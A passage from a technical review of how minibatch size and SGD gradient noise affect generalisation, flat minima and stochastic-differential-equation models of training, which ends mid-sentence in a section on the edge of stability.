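Training with fewer updates does not always cause a large generalisation gap. Goyal and colleagues fixed training at 90 passes through ImageNet, so increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 cut the number of updates from about 450,000 to 14,000. The error rate rose only slightly, from 23.60% to 23.74%.

The large batch's error depended on the learning rate. Leaving the rate unchanged gave an error of 41.67%, Hoffer and colleagues' square-root rule gave 26.22%, and the linear scaling rule gave 23.74%. Without the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, the error was 24.84%. At 16,384 images and above, where the validation error rose, the training error was worse too, so those networks had trouble fitting the training data itself.

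Neither rule works everywhere, however. Hoffer and colleagues found that linear scaling did less well on CIFAR-10. Goyal and colleagues' experiment shows that making 32 times fewer updates need not hurt, but it doesn't show what happens when the noise goes away, because linear scaling keeps the noise-to-step ratio fixed.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, held tuning effort fixed instead of using scaling rules. For each batch size, they searched separately for the best learning rate, momentum and, where they used one, learning-rate schedule, usually with 100 trials. They trained 168,160 models on seven image and text datasets and counted the updates each batch size needed to reach a set validation error. As the idea of a critical batch size suggests, doubling the batch size halved the number of updates only up to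 a certain size, which ranged from 16 to 8,192. Larger batches never needed more updates.

They concluded that earlier studies disagreed largely because of their budgets and tuning. A study that tunes the learning rate at one batch size and then applies a rule to the others favours the size it tuned. Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. They had also presumably computed batch normalisation over each full large batch, which Hoffer and colleagues showed can lower accuracy.

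Even after careful tuning, the better batch size could depend on how the training budget was set. Large batches did better when runs had equal numbers of updates, and small batches did better when runs had equal numbers of passes over the data. Shallue and colleagues could train long enough for accuracy to nearly level off on only two small image datasets. This took millions of updates at small batch sizes and thousands of passes at large ones. The remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be chance.

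Tuning did not remove every advantage of small batches, though. On ImageNet, Shallue and colleagues could not reach the target error of 25% within the budget with batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones, as one would expect if small-batch noise already limits overfitting. It was also an option in the search on the two small datasets, so it may partly explain why there was almost no gap there. A later study by Smith, Elsen and De (2020) still found a significant gap after a grid search over learning rates.

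### Training without gradient noise

A more direct test is to remove the noise completely. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at every step. They computed batch normalisation over fixed blocks of 128 pictures so that it would add no randomness. With the usual settings, full-batch training was about 20 points worse than SGD. They then added these ingredients in turn:

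| Training | Passes | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Plus gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

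Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient exceeds a set length. Together with the longer schedule, it recovered about 18 of the 20 points without adding noise or imitating its effects, so most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. The last two points look more like a true generalisation gap, because with clipping the training loss was similar to SGD's, but the error on new pictures was about 6% instead of 4%.

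The gradient penalty closed that remainder. It adds to the loss a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} |g_b|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} |g_b - G|^2$$

where $g_b$ is the gradient on block $b$, $m$ is the number of blocks and $G$ is the full gradient. Geiping and colleagues took this penalty from theoretical work on the implicit bias of SGD with finite steps. The last term is the variance between blocks, which is what makes small-batch gradients noisy. The penalty therefore steers training towards weights where small batches would agree with one another, without drawing any batches at random. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty gave no improvement. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, within the variation between runs, as one would expect if SGD already gets most of the benefit.

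These runs still flipped and cropped the pictures at random. When Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness, full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its default settings and 90.07% for SGD with a better learning rate. With a fixed training set of ten altered copies of every picture, full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. The same settings matched SGD on three other architectures. A fourth, VGG-16, needed looser clipping and then came within run-to-run variation of SGD.

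Good generalisation on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require randomness, although closing the last two points took a penalty modelled on SGD's own bias. Noise may still be what finds good solutions in ordinary training. In plots of the loss along a random direction, the final full-batch network looked about as flat as the SGD one, so flatness doesn't require noise either.

Crude substitutes for small-batch noise did not work. Adding random noise to every full-batch gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it from 75.42% to only 79.25%. If noise helps, its shape seems to matter as well as its size.

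### When training data are not repeated

All of these image classifiers trained on each picture many times. Developers usually pretrain language models in a single pass over the data, or close to it, so almost every batch is new to the model. The training loss on a new batch also estimates the loss on unseen text, so a network is unlikely to fit its training data well but generalise badly.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether small batches still help in this setting. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text and compared batch sizes at equal numbers of updates. When they repeated a subset of about 100 million tokens, large batches had lower loss at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small ones. When the text was always fresh, large batches kept the lower loss throughout. Image classifiers showed the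 same pattern.

Comparing models after equal numbers of updates favours the larger batch here, since it reads more new text. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Vyas and colleagues trained one model with a batch of 64 and a low-noise model with a batch of 512, then switched the first to 512 after 2,880 updates. Its loss fell quickly and then followed the same curve as the low-noise model's, with a delay. At equal loss, the predictions of a model switched in this way differed from those of a low-noise model about as much as the predictions of two low-noise models with different random seeds differed from each other. The noise had slowed training without leading to a different kind of solution.

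One pass over the 6,000 insecure-code examples also repeats no data, so this result gives some reason to doubt that batch noise changes what a fine-tuned model learns. The evidence is indirect because Vyas and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and compared predictions on the kind of data used in training. That comparison would not show a difference limited to unrelated domains.

The gap reappears when language models train on the same data for several passes. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a pool of one billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) and the number of passes separately for each batch size. This removes the usual objections about tuning and unequal budgets. The lowest validation loss for a model with 1.5 billion weights was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences, after 20 passes, and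 3.124 with batches of 512, after 8 passes. Models with 153 and 474 million weights also did better with batches of 64.

Late in training, the larger batch had the lower training loss but still did worse on new text, so too few updates cannot explain the difference. Min thinks gradient noise is the likely reason. But more noise was not always better. Batches of 16 eventually reached a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher validation loss, which Min attributes to overfitting from the additional updates.

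Other regularisers could replace part of the small-batch advantage here too. Min cut the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same weights for reading and predicting tokens, and applied weight decay to those shared weights. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, these changes narrowed the gap between batches of 64 and 512 from 0.147 to 0.084. In the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128.

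## Stochastic differential equations as a model of SGD

The experiments with image classifiers suggest that noise can affect which solution training reaches, but not how. Most theoretical arguments for premise 2, that noise selects flat minima, replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE). An SDE describes something that moves continuously under a predictable push, called the drift, and a random one. Physicists use SDEs to model particles jostled by heat, and their results on how long a particle stays in a valley can then be used to estimate how long training stays near a minimum.

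### From separate steps to a continuous equation

Lanconelli and Lauria (2022), in *A note on diffusion limits for stochastic gradient descent*, go through the derivation for batches of one. For a general batch size $B$, it starts by splitting the batch gradient into the full gradient and an error:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\nabla L(w_k) + \eta\,\xi_k$$

The error $\xi_k$ is zero on average and has covariance $\Sigma(w_k)/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the per-example gradient covariance. The next step replaces this error with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of the same covariance. If $z_k$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, the update becomes

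$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\nabla L(w_k) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(w_k)^{1/2}\,\sqrt{\eta}\,z_k$$

This has the same form as the Euler scheme, a standard method for simulating an SDE on a computer. An SDE $dw = b(w)\,dt + s(w)\,dZ_t$ has a drift $b$ and a random term driven by Brownian motion $Z_t$, a random path whose change over a time $h$ is Gaussian with variance $h$. The Euler scheme moves forward in short steps of length $h$:

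$$w(t+h) = w(t) + b(w)\,h + s(w)\,\sqrt{h}\,z$$

Setting $h = \eta$ and matching the terms gives $b = -\nabla L$ and $s = \sqrt{\eta/B}\,\Sigma^{1/2}$. The SDE for SGD is therefore

$$dw = -\nabla L(w)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(w)^{1/2}\,dZ_t$$

where the time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the learning rate and batch size enter this equation only through their ratio. This gives another way to derive the linear scaling rule. An image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 learned at nearly the same pace, per pass through the data, as one trained with 0.005 and batches of 640.

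The derivation assumes small steps and Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is a reasonable assumption for moderately large batches, because averages of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Lanconelli and Lauria proved that the SDE emerges even when the errors at individual steps are not Gaussian, because the sum of many small errors becomes Gaussian anyway. Their proof requires that the gradients and the noise covariance don't change too abruptly with the weights. It also holds the noise strength fixed while the steps shrink, because if both shrank, the noise would disappear and leave plain gradient descent.

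In *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, Li, Tai and E (2018) proved a bound on the error of this approximation. Over a training time fixed in advance, the average of any well-behaved function of the weights differs between SGD and the SDE by at most a constant times the learning rate. The bound applies only to averages over many runs, and it doesn't cover the unlimited training times that some of the arguments for flat minima need.

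### Equal noise in every direction

The SDE is easiest to solve when the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and at every point. By analogy with heat, define the temperature as $T = \eta\sigma^2/(2B)$. If many runs start from different places, the density $p$ of their weights changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\left(p\,\nabla L + T\,\nabla p\right)$$

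The first term in the brackets comes from the drift, which carries the runs downhill. The second comes from the noise, which spreads them from crowded regions to emptier ones. The density stops changing when the two cancel, so that $p\,\nabla L = -T\,\nabla p$. The solution is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L(w)}{T}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2B\,L(w)}{\eta\sigma^2}\right)$$

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave this density too, though with a different constant in the exponent.

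Recall the loss curve with a sharp minimum of curvature 100 at $w = -1$ and a flat one of curvature 1 at $w = 2$. Near a minimum with loss $L_0$ and curvature $h$, the loss is about $L_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ at a distance $x$. The share of runs there is proportional to

$$e^{-L_0/T}\int e^{-hx^2/(2T)}\,dx = e^{-L_0/T}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi T}{h}}$$

If both minima have the same loss, the flat one has $\sqrt{100/1} = 10$ times as many runs near it as the sharp one. Equivalently, a single very long run spends ten elevenths of its time near the flat minimum. The temperature cancels out of this ratio, so when the losses are equal, more noise does not increase the share of runs near the flat minimum.

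Noise does matter when the sharp minimum is deeper. If its loss is lower by $\Delta$, the ratio becomes $10\,e^{-\Delta/T}$, which equals 1 at $T = \Delta/\ln 10 \approx 0.43\,\Delta$. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Temperature | Noise-to-step ratio | Flat mass / sharp mass | Time near the flat minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.043 | 0.087 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.087 | 0.174 | 3.2 | 76% |
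| 0.434 | 0.869 | 7.9 | 89% |

In this model, then, more noise favours flat minima only by making training care less about a lower loss elsewhere.

With many weights, the factor of 10 becomes $\sqrt{\det H_{\text{sharp}}/\det H_{\text{flat}}}$. The determinant of a Hessian is the product of its curvatures, so small differences across many directions can multiply into a large factor. If the sharp minimum is twice as curved in each of 100 directions, the factor is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. But the formula fails for networks with more weights than data points, because some curvatures at a perfect fit are zero, which makes the determinant zero.

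The bigger problem is how long runs take to reach these shares, because they must cross the barrier between the minima many times. If the loss follows the two parabolas until they meet, the barrier is about 3.7 above the flat minimum. The typical crossing time grows like $e^{3.7/T}$, which is about $10^{37}$ at a temperature of 0.043. Jastrzębski and colleagues considered these assumptions too restrictive to apply directly to real networks.

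### SGD as approximate Bayesian sampling

The density $e^{-L/T}$ also appears in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability, the posterior, to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing the best one. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of $N$ training examples, plus a term for prior beliefs about the weights, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-NL}$. With equal noise in every direction, SGD would therefore sample from the posterior if $T = 1/N$, which requires a learning rate of $2B/(N\sigma^2)$.

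Smith and Le used this connection to explain why noisy training might generalise well, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They compared minima by their evidence, which is the total posterior mass around each one:

$$\text{evidence} \approx \exp\left\{-\left(C(w_0) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}\right)\right\}$$

Here $C$ is the loss summed over the examples, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of $C$ at the minimum $w_0$. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises sharp minima.

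A small difference in loss can outweigh the Bayesian penalty for sharpness, so flatness determines which minimum has more mass only when the two fit almost equally well. In the two-minimum example, if $T = 1/N$ and the sharp minimum's loss is lower by 0.1, 23 training examples are enough to cancel the flat minimum's tenfold advantage. With 100 examples, the sharp minimum has about 2,200 times the mass of the flat one.

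Smith and Le predicted that an intermediate batch size would work best, since too little noise leaves training in sharp minima and too much worsens the fit. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. However, penalising large weights greatly reduced the difference between small-batch and full-batch training. The sampling argument requires noise that is constant and equal in every direction, and Smith and Le acknowledged that real minibatch noise is neither. To support the argument despite this mismatch, they relied on Keskar and colleagues' finding that small batches reach flatter minima.

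Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, allowed the noise to differ between directions, but studied only one minimum at a time. They assumed that the loss near it is quadratic, with Hessian $H$, and that the noise covariance $\Sigma$ is constant there. The SDE then becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a pull towards the centre grows with distance. The weights settle into a Gaussian cloud whose covariance $V$ satisfies

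$$VH + HV = \frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

The posterior is also Gaussian, with covariance $H^{-1}/N$. For a model with $D$ weights, the learning rate that brings the two closest is

$$\eta^* = \frac{2B}{N}\cdot\frac{D}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

An exact match requires replacing the learning rate with the matrix $(2B/N)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is impractical for a large network.

Without that matrix, the match can be poor. If the noise covariance equals the Hessian, the solution is $V = \frac{\eta}{2B}I$, so the weights spread equally in every direction. The posterior is ten times wider along a direction of curvature 1 than along one of curvature 100. SGD therefore explores flat directions much less than a true Bayesian sampler would. Mandt and colleagues' analysis also can't predict which minimum training will reach. It assumes that the weights are already near a minimum and that the curvature is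 positive in every direction, which excludes the level directions of an overparameterised network.

### Escaping sharp minima

If gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, a direction of curvature $h$ has noise variance $h/B$, and so an effective temperature of $\eta h/(2B)$. The effective temperature is therefore higher in a sharp minimum than in a flat one, and SGD escapes the sharp one sooner.

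Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated how much sooner. They adapted a classical calculation by the physicist Kramers of how long a particle takes to escape from a valley over the lowest point of its rim, called a saddle. For SGD, the average escape time is

$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|h_b|}\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{h_a} + \frac{1-s}{|h_b|}\right)\right]$$

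Here $\Delta L$ is the barrier height, $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the curvatures along the escape path at the minimum and the saddle, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature of the minimum is inside the exponential, which is why Xie and colleagues say that SGD favours flat minima "exponentially". With equal noise in every direction, the curvature appears only in front of the exponential, as a square root.

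To see the size of the effect, take a barrier of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01, a saddle curvature of −10 and $s = 0.5$. Dividing the escape time by the learning rate gives the number of steps:

| Batch size | Steps to leave the sharp minimum (curvature 100) | Steps to leave the flat minimum (curvature 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 2 | 3.8 million | $4 \times 10^{49}$ |

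Here, training with a batch size of one stays in the flat minimum about $10^{21}$ times as long as in the sharp one. If the noise were equal in every direction, it would stay only ten times as long.

The ratio is even larger for a batch of two, so given unlimited time, the larger batch would favour the flat minimum more strongly. But small batches leave the sharp minimum sooner. A run of 100,000 steps will probably leave it with a batch of one, but will probably still be there with a batch of two. In this theory, premise 2 holds for training runs of realistic length because less noisy runs get stuck in sharp minima, not because noise strengthens the eventual preference for flatness.

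The calculation assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, that the noise is weak, and that the weights have time to settle inside a valley before leaving it. Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on networks with 10 hidden units per layer. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with batch size, learning rate and sharpness as predicted. These tests support the formula in small models but don't show that large networks have isolated valleys of this kind. Xie and colleagues also report that follow-up work using the same theory found that Adam has a much weaker tendency than SGD to select flat minima.

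Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, object that such calculations leave out the growth of the noise with the loss. When they included this for a squared-error loss, the escape rate depended on the ratio of the losses at the saddle and the minimum, not on their difference:

$$\text{escape rate} \propto \left[\frac{L_{\text{saddle}}}{L_{\text{min}}}\right]^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h_a} + 1 - \frac{n}{2}\right)}$$

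where $n$ is the number of directions with large curvature. Suppose the exponent is −10 and the barrier is 0.1 high. If the loss at the minimum is 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the escape rate carries a factor of about 1 in 1,000. If the loss at the minimum is 0.01, the ratio is 11 and the factor is about 1 in 26 billion. At zero loss the noise disappears, and training never escapes.

SGD still escapes sharp minima faster in Mori and colleagues' formula, because the escape rate rises with $h_a$, as it does with $n$. In a two-weight simulation in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), flatter minima also took longer to escape in every case. The simulation reproduced how often SGD escaped when the noise grew with the loss, but not when the noise was constant.

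Rigorous results are much less precise. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) studies the SDE without assuming noise in every direction, since a network with more weights than examples has noise in fewer directions than it has weights. At first, most runs that start near a minimum gather around it. The average time to leave is at least proportional to $B/\eta$ and, as long as there is noise in at least one fixed direction, at most exponential in $B/\eta$. These bounds are too loose to determine whether escape is common or practically impossible in a real training run.

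In experiments, ordinary networks trained with more noise reached flatter minima. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on small pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000. Runs with a higher noise-to-step ratio ended at points where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was smaller. This agrees with the escape theory, but the networks could also have moved to flatter points within a single valley, without crossing any barriers.

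### Drifting along a valley of perfect fits

If the minima form a connected valley, as they do in overparameterised networks, noise can move the parameters to a flatter minimum without leaving the valley. For example, the earlier model that multiplies its input by $ab$ fits its one training example anywhere on the curve $ab = 1$. With a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures) at a point on the curve is $a^2 + b^2$. The flattest fit with positive weights is therefore $a = b = 1$.

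Now add label noise, so that the target at each step is $1+\delta$ or $1-\delta$ at random. If $r$ is the error in the output, one step of SGD replaces $a$ with $a - \eta r b$ and $b$ with $b - \eta r a$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

The imbalance between $a^2$ and $b^2$ shrinks whether $r$ is positive or negative, so random noise moves the parameters steadily towards the flattest point. Without label noise, $r$ is zero everywhere on the curve, and the parameters stay where they first reach it.

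This drift is slow. If training starts at $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1$, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.01% per step, compared with about 4% for an error in the fit. The imbalance takes about 7,000 steps to halve, which lowers the trace from 4.25 to 2.74. Making the learning rate ten times smaller multiplies the number of steps by ten for fitting and by a hundred for the drift.

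Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found the same effect in general networks with a squared-error loss. Label noise shakes the weights across the valley. Where the valley is narrow, the shaking carries them further up the walls, and the gradient there pushes them, on average, towards a wider part. Blanc and colleagues proved that a perfect fit attracts training only if it is a local minimum of the Hessian's trace among the perfect fits. Their proof covered only very small movements.

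Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended this to larger movements. For small learning rates, SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta\,\delta^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(w)$$

The noise-to-step ratio sets the strength of the penalty on sharpness. Their theorem requires the network's outputs to vary smoothly with the weights, and the learning rate to stay clearly below the level at which training becomes unstable. It also requires that the loss not be too level just above its minimum, and that training start close to a perfect fit. Under these conditions, training very probably comes near a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is almost zero, though that point may not be the flattest perfect fit.

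Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path, and for any kind of noise. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The loss has three continuous derivatives.
2. The minima form a smooth surface, and the loss curves upwards in every direction that leads off it.
3. Training starts in a region around this surface from which gradient descent with infinitely small steps would reach it.
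4. The equation for the limiting path has a solution for all time, and that solution stays in the region.

As the learning rate goes to zero, the distribution of the weights after $t/\eta^2$ steps then approaches that of a path $Y(t)$ on the surface. With label noise, $\Sigma = cH$ for some constant $c$, and the path follows

$$dY = -\frac{1}{4}\,P\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\left[cH(Y)\right]dt$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. This equation has no random term, so the path heads steadily downhill in the trace. If the noise is instead equal in every direction, the weights also wander at random along the surface. Their drift then lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures, the counterpart of the determinant that decided between the two separate minima.

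A lower trace sometimes means a simpler function. Blanc and colleagues trained a model to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. It fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but its error on new ones fell to zero only with the noise. Li, Wang and Arora proved a similar benefit for a model that must find a few relevant inputs among many. With label noise, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. However, these tasks were well chosen to show the effect. In other cases, such as the curve $ab = 1$, the drift reduces the trace without changing the function.

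Unlike label noise, ordinary minibatch noise vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly, so plain SGD stays at a bad perfect fit if it starts there, as Damian and colleagues note. But Blanc and colleagues point out that SGD with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with the labels $y+\delta$ and $y-\delta$. They suggest that any data the model can't fit exactly might have a similar effect. Such data could include the text that language models learn from.

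Even then, a fine-tuning run may be too short for the drift to matter. One pass over the insecure-code data at a batch size of 4 takes 1,500 updates, which in the $ab$ example would remove only 14% of the imbalance. Schreiber and Goldstein's 43 updates would remove 0.4%. A language model trained with Adam will have different rates, but in the SGD theory the number of steps needed to fit the data grows like $1/\eta$, while the number needed to drift towards flatter fits grows like $1/\eta^2$.

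## Where the stochastic differential equation model fails

The SDE replaces SGD's separate steps with continuous motion, and the actual errors in its batch gradients with Gaussian noise. In many ordinary settings, neither change makes much difference to test accuracy. But the SDE becomes inaccurate when steps are long or batches are large, and it doesn't capture a way of reaching flat minima that needs no noise. This matters for premise 2 because a higher learning rate makes training noisier and its steps longer, and the longer steps may be what favours flat minima.

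### Testing the SDE against SGD

Simulating the SDE directly would take many tiny steps, each of which needs the full gradient and the noise covariance over the whole training set. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way. Their method, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), takes $l$ steps of length $\eta/l$ for every step of SGD. Shorter steps alone would also reduce the noise, so SVAG draws two batches at each step and combines their gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$:

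$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_1 + \frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_2$$

With $l = 1$, this is $g_1$, so SVAG is ordinary SGD. With $l = 5$, it is $2g_1 - g_2$. On average this still equals the full gradient, but its variance is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ times that of one batch's gradient, so five steps, each a fifth as long, add as much noise as one step of SGD.

Li, Malladi and Arora proved that, for smooth enough losses, SVAG approaches the SDE as $l$ grows, with an error of at most a constant divided by $l$. Unlike the earlier bound by Li, Tai and E, theirs doesn't require a tiny learning rate. If accuracy stays the same as $l$ increases, neither the length of SGD's steps nor the non-Gaussian part of its noise matters much for accuracy.

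On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, residual and VGG networks had nearly the same accuracy curve for every $l$ from 1 to 32. The curves also matched when the learning rate rose and fell during training. On CIFAR-100, they matched for networks with batch normalisation. But networks with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, did better as $l$ increased, so the SDE was not an accurate model of SGD for these networks.

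Li, Malladi and Arora tested the Gaussian assumption separately by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the minibatch noise to the full gradient. An image classifier trained this way reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for full-batch training with the same learning rate and number of steps. When Geiping and colleagues added cruder random noise, accuracy fell, so the noise's covariance seems to be what matters.

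*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that SVAG never computes the SDE's drift or random term, and that two algorithms with the same SDE can agree with each other even if the SDE is wrong. The convergence theorem answers much of this objection, because it guarantees that SVAG is close to the SDE when $l$ is large enough. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the constant in its error bound, and its smoothness conditions often fail for real networks, so nobody can be sure that $l = 32$ is large enough.

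SVAG can also show which benefits depend on finite steps. In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023), SGD with momentum beat plain SGD on CIFAR-10, but the advantage faded as $l$ increased. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) extended SVAG to Adam by also adjusting the averaging parameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

### When the gradient outweighs the noise

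Li, Malladi and Arora also worked out when the SDE must fail. They studied networks with normalisation layers, whose outputs stay the same if all the weights are multiplied by the same number. The gradient is then at right angles to the list of weights $w$. A continuous path that always moves at right angles to $w$ goes around a circle, but a straight step of finite length ends outside the circle, so it makes the weights larger. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks them again. When the two effects balance, the average squared length of the weights is about

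$$\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}\left(|G|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}\right) \text{ for SGD, but } \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B} \text{ for the SDE}$$

SGD and the SDE are close only if the squared gradient $|G|^2$ is small compared with the noise. If "close" means within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which suited their experiments, the SDE must fail once $|G|^2$ exceeds $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, that is, once the batch size $B$ is larger than McCandlish and colleagues' simple noise scale, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$.

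A similar calculation predicts when the linear scaling rule will fail, using a single run with small batches. If the noise in that run is ten times $|G|^2$, for example, the rule must fail for batches more than $2 \times (1 + 10) = 22$ times as large. In experiments, accuracy dropped close to the predicted batch sizes. For one residual network, failure was expected at a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, and SVAG and SGD did follow different paths there.

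The linear scaling rule can still work where the SDE fails, because Goyal and colleagues' derivation of it assumes a nearly constant gradient but doesn't assume Gaussian noise.

### Steps that are too long for the curvature

The effect of finite steps is easiest to see without noise. On the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, the gradient is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{k+1} = (1-\eta h)\,w_k$$

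If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step takes the weight to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. When the curvature is 20, for example, taking 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.09 shrinks the distance from the minimum to about 1% of its starting value, but taking them at 0.11 makes it about 38 times larger. In the continuous version, $dw = -hw\,dt$, the weight is $w(0)\,e^{-ht}$, which approaches zero for any positive curvature.

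The two minima in the earlier example have curvatures of 100 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.03, the distance from the sharp minimum doubles at every step, while the distance from the flat one shrinks by 3%. Full-batch training can therefore settle only in the flat minimum, even though it has no noise to push it out of the sharp one.

Noise adds to the instability if it grows with the distance from the minimum. Li, Tai and E showed that the SDE itself can then diverge because of its variance, even when its drift points towards the minimum. Suppose the per-example noise has standard deviation $s|w|$. The average of $w^2$ shrinks under SGD only if

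$$\eta h^2 + \frac{\eta s^2}{B} < 2h$$

The first term comes from the step length and the second from the noise. The SDE's condition has only the second term, while the condition for full-batch training has only the first, which recovers $\eta h < 2$. Reducing the batch size is the cleaner way to test the effect of noise because it increases only the second term, whereas raising the learning rate increases both.

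### The edge of stability

In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, so instability need not make training diverge. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full batches and tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which they called the sharpness. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above that value.

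In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more and more widely. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training then recovered, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite many short rises. When they cut the learning rate to 0.0067 midway through another run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold of 300.

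The step size can greatly limit sharpness. With almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG image classifier rose from about 6 to 2,228. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would have needed a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, it trained the network in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in many other image classifiers and in a transformer trained on text, although very wide networks sharpened less. With a cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually fell at the end of training.

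Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Suppose the weights swing a distance $x$ either side of a point $\bar{w}$, along the sharpest direction $u$. If $S$ is the sharpness, the gradient at one end of the swing is approximately

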